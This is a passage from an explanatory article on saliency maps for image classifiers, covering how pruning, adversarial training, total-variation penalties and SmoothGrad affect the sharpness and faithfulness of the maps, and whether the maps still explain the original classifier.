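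The unpruned network classified 84.15% of the test images correctly. Accuracy was lowest with 10% of the weights removed (83.08%) and highest with 30% removed (85.58%). It was still 83.99% with 70% removed, so pruning improved the maps with little loss of accuracy. The Gini index peaked at about 10% pruning for plain gradients and 20% for integrated gradients, then levelled off. Faithfulness, measured by pixel removal, peaked at 20% for plain gradients. For integrated gradients, it was largely unchanged up to 20%, improved beyond 30%, and was highest at 50–70%.

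The gains therefore end at different pruning levels depending on the measure. The example maps looked sharper at 10–30% pruning, but background noise returned at 50% and above, where integrated gradients scored best on faithfulness. Suwal and colleagues also grouped image patches by the network's internal activity to see which visual concepts it used for "parachute". Up to 20% pruning, the main concepts were still canopies and sky. From 30%, they were increasingly mixed with unrelated textures, and by 70% most were mixed or irrelevant.

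These results come from one network design and one data set. The unpruned network reached only 84% accuracy, compared with 96% for the ordinary ResNet-18 in the March 2026 study, so light pruning may help a well-trained classifier less.

### Explaining a different classifier

All these methods replace the classifier that someone may have wanted to explain. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gives 90.9% accuracy and adversarial training 80.5%, so the two classifiers must disagree on at least 10.4% of the test images. Even when they agree, they may use different evidence. If a hospital's X-ray classifier relies on a character printed on the images, an adversarially trained replacement might not use the character and might produce a clean map of the lungs, which would not show the fault in the classifier the hospital uses.

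The objection doesn't apply to a developer who deploys the retrained classifier, because its maps then explain the decisions people receive. If an ordinary classifier responds to scattered pixels, a faithful map of it must also be scattered, so a developer who wants a map that is both faithful and tidy has to change the classifier.

Erion and colleagues go furthest in this direction by penalising the total variation of the classifier's relevance maps during training, which targets spatial smoothness directly. The maps became visibly smoother and the classifier became more robust to noisy images, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93% to 85%. They chose the penalty weight that gave the smoothest maps while keeping accuracy within 10% of the original. With a limit of 1%, the gain in robustness was modest but still significant.

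Someone who has to explain a fixed classifier can't use these training methods, and smoothing its maps afterwards raises a similar objection, because SmoothGrad's average over noisy copies of the input is the gradient of a smoothed version of the classifier. For example, a ReLU unit with an input of −0.1 is off and has a gradient of 0. If the noise at its input has a standard deviation of 0.15, about a quarter of the copies turn it on, and the averaged gradient is 0.25. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure the "explanation gap", the difference in fine detail between the maps of the original and smoothed functions. This measures how much detail the smoothing removed, but not whether that detail was evidence.
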